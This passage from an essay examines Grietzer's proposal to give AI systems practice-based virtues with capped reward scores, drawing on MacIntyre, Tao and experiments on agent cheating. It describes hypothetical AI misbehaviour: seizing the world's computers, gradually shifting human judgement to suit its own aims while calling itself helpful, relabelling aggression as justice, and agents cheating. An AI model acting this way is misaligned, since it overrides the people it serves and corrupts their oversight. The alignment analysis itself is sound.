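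Grietzer can say something similar about mathematics, where bribing a referee isn't a mathematical action. But he accepts that virtues like honesty have no such boundary, so for them his account has to rely more on the balance between the two scores. The formula doesn't determine where the caps should be or explain why someone would acquire them.

### Mathematics and the world's computers

An AI devoted to mathematics might want every computer on Earth. Grietzer's first answer is that if it promotes mathematics mathematically, it will try to influence the future only by producing excellent mathematical work. But he sees that this doesn't settle which actions count as part of the work. A mathematician picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines. An AI mathematician might open a programming console, search for new papers, or strip the planet for computing power.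 Neither list has an obvious point where the actions stop being part of mathematics.

He therefore proposes separate "support practices" for obtaining resources and looking after the people involved. A good couples' therapist, for example, supports a relationship without being part of it, and her work has its own standards. Grietzer recognises that the same problem can then arise in the support practices. He imagines an AI therapist on Mars that is devoted to one couple's marriage and harvests the Earth to become a better therapist for them.

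In the end he relies on the virtues. An AI that goes about everything kindly, honestly and respectfully won't harvest the Earth, whatever else it is trying to do. MacIntyre gives the virtues a similar role among people. Practices such as chess and medicine need institutions such as clubs and hospitals, which have to compete for money and status. He thinks practices can resist corruption by these institutions only if some of the people involved are just, brave and truthful.

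So the form of a practice doesn't by itself make a mathematical AI safe. The AI's safety depends on whether its kindness is the kindness we want. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* supports part of Grietzer's view. It argues that safety will depend largely on an AI's motives for rejecting harmful actions, and less on whether it wants the same long-term outcomes as people. But it also argues that these motives need not be especially human-like. If that is right, engineers may not need to reproduce human practices to get the protection Grietzer wants from them.

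### Who decides what is excellent?

A practice in MacIntyre's sense requires people to let others correct them, but the formula doesn't. It uses a rating of how honest or mathematical an action is without specifying whose rating. An amateur who believes he has proved a famous conjecture might take every objection as a sign of jealousy. He rates his own work very highly, and each paper gives him the confidence and material for another. By his own rating, he is promoting mathematics mathematically. Grietzer's optional third score doesn't help, because it counts how well other people act, not what they think of him. The formula therefore leaves out the difference between being right and seeming right to oneself, which shard theorists also had trouble explaining about communities.

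Grietzer does better when he writes about whole practices. He says that people who value a practice try to shape it by contributing their best work, and that the practice as a whole then selects what lasts. No individual's theory of where mathematics should go determines the outcome. Scientists who trusted their own theories more than this process might use fraud, threats and bribes to spread what they believed to be true. Tao's recent essay supports Grietzer. A proof contributes fully to mathematics only when other mathematicians have digested it, and Tao writes that this acceptance "cannot be optimized purely by the authors and their tools".

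An engineer could try to build this into a shard by letting other people supply the rating, but an agent can influence the people who rate it. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers an AI that learns what is good from human judgement and culture. Since both can change gradually, an AI with other aims might shift them in its own favour. It could do so while regarding itself as helpful, much as people who are good at influencing others prefer to call it inspiration or leadership. Grietzer could say that such an AI would be promoting honesty dishonestly, which is true by today's standards, but the AI might be changing those standards.

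Sinnicks (2014), in *Practices, Governance, and Politics*, calls MacIntyre's practices "cognitively closed", because people without experience of a practice don't know enough to say who is doing it well. If so, engineers who don't do mathematics could not write a rating for mathematical excellence. Tao, in his earlier essay, is less strict. He wants outsiders to join the debate about what a field should value, in case the insiders have settled on something sterile. Finding qualified judges is less of a problem for kindness and honesty, which nearly everyone has practised.

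Even good judges may rate the wrong thing when an agent tries hard to please them. A commenter raised this objection to *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), a separate proposal to give AIs virtues such as integrity and kindness, noting that courage can turn into recklessness and humility into a show. The commenter also feared that an AI might call its aggression justice by deciding that its opponent had broken his word first, or might push its virtues on everyone else. Grietzer's caps limit how much an agent will sacrifice for future virtue, but they don't prevent it from misdescribing what it is doing now.

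### What would count as a test?

Grietzer reports no experiments in either text. In 2023 he said he didn't know whether ordinary reinforcement would produce a shard with two capped scores, even for a trait that met his conditions. He was somewhat encouraged by human values that seem to have this form, but acknowledged that people may acquire such values through some special feature of human minds or surroundings.

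An appendix to the 2026 essay outlines how researchers might try. A language model would rate each action for kindness, say, and the total reward for kindness would level off. The AI would also have to be able to become more capable without becoming less kind, as an engineering manager can learn to get more done while staying nice. The trained model would then help build a better rating, which human experts would check, and the cycle would repeat. This last step comes closest to MacIntyre's account, because the standard can change as the agent gets better at meeting it.

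Vaid's experiments on cheating provide some indirect evidence about self-promotion. An honest teammate's warning made agents much less likely to cheat, and a teammate's accepted cheat made them much more likely to, so both honesty and dishonesty can promote themselves in others. Neither result shows what happens to a single agent over time. To study that, researchers could train one group of agents on Grietzer's capped reward and another on the total honesty of their future behaviour, then offer both groups a lie that would bring them many later chances to be honest. If Grietzer's proposal is right, the first group will usually refuse the lie but will still leave out a small detail when doing so makes later honesty easier.
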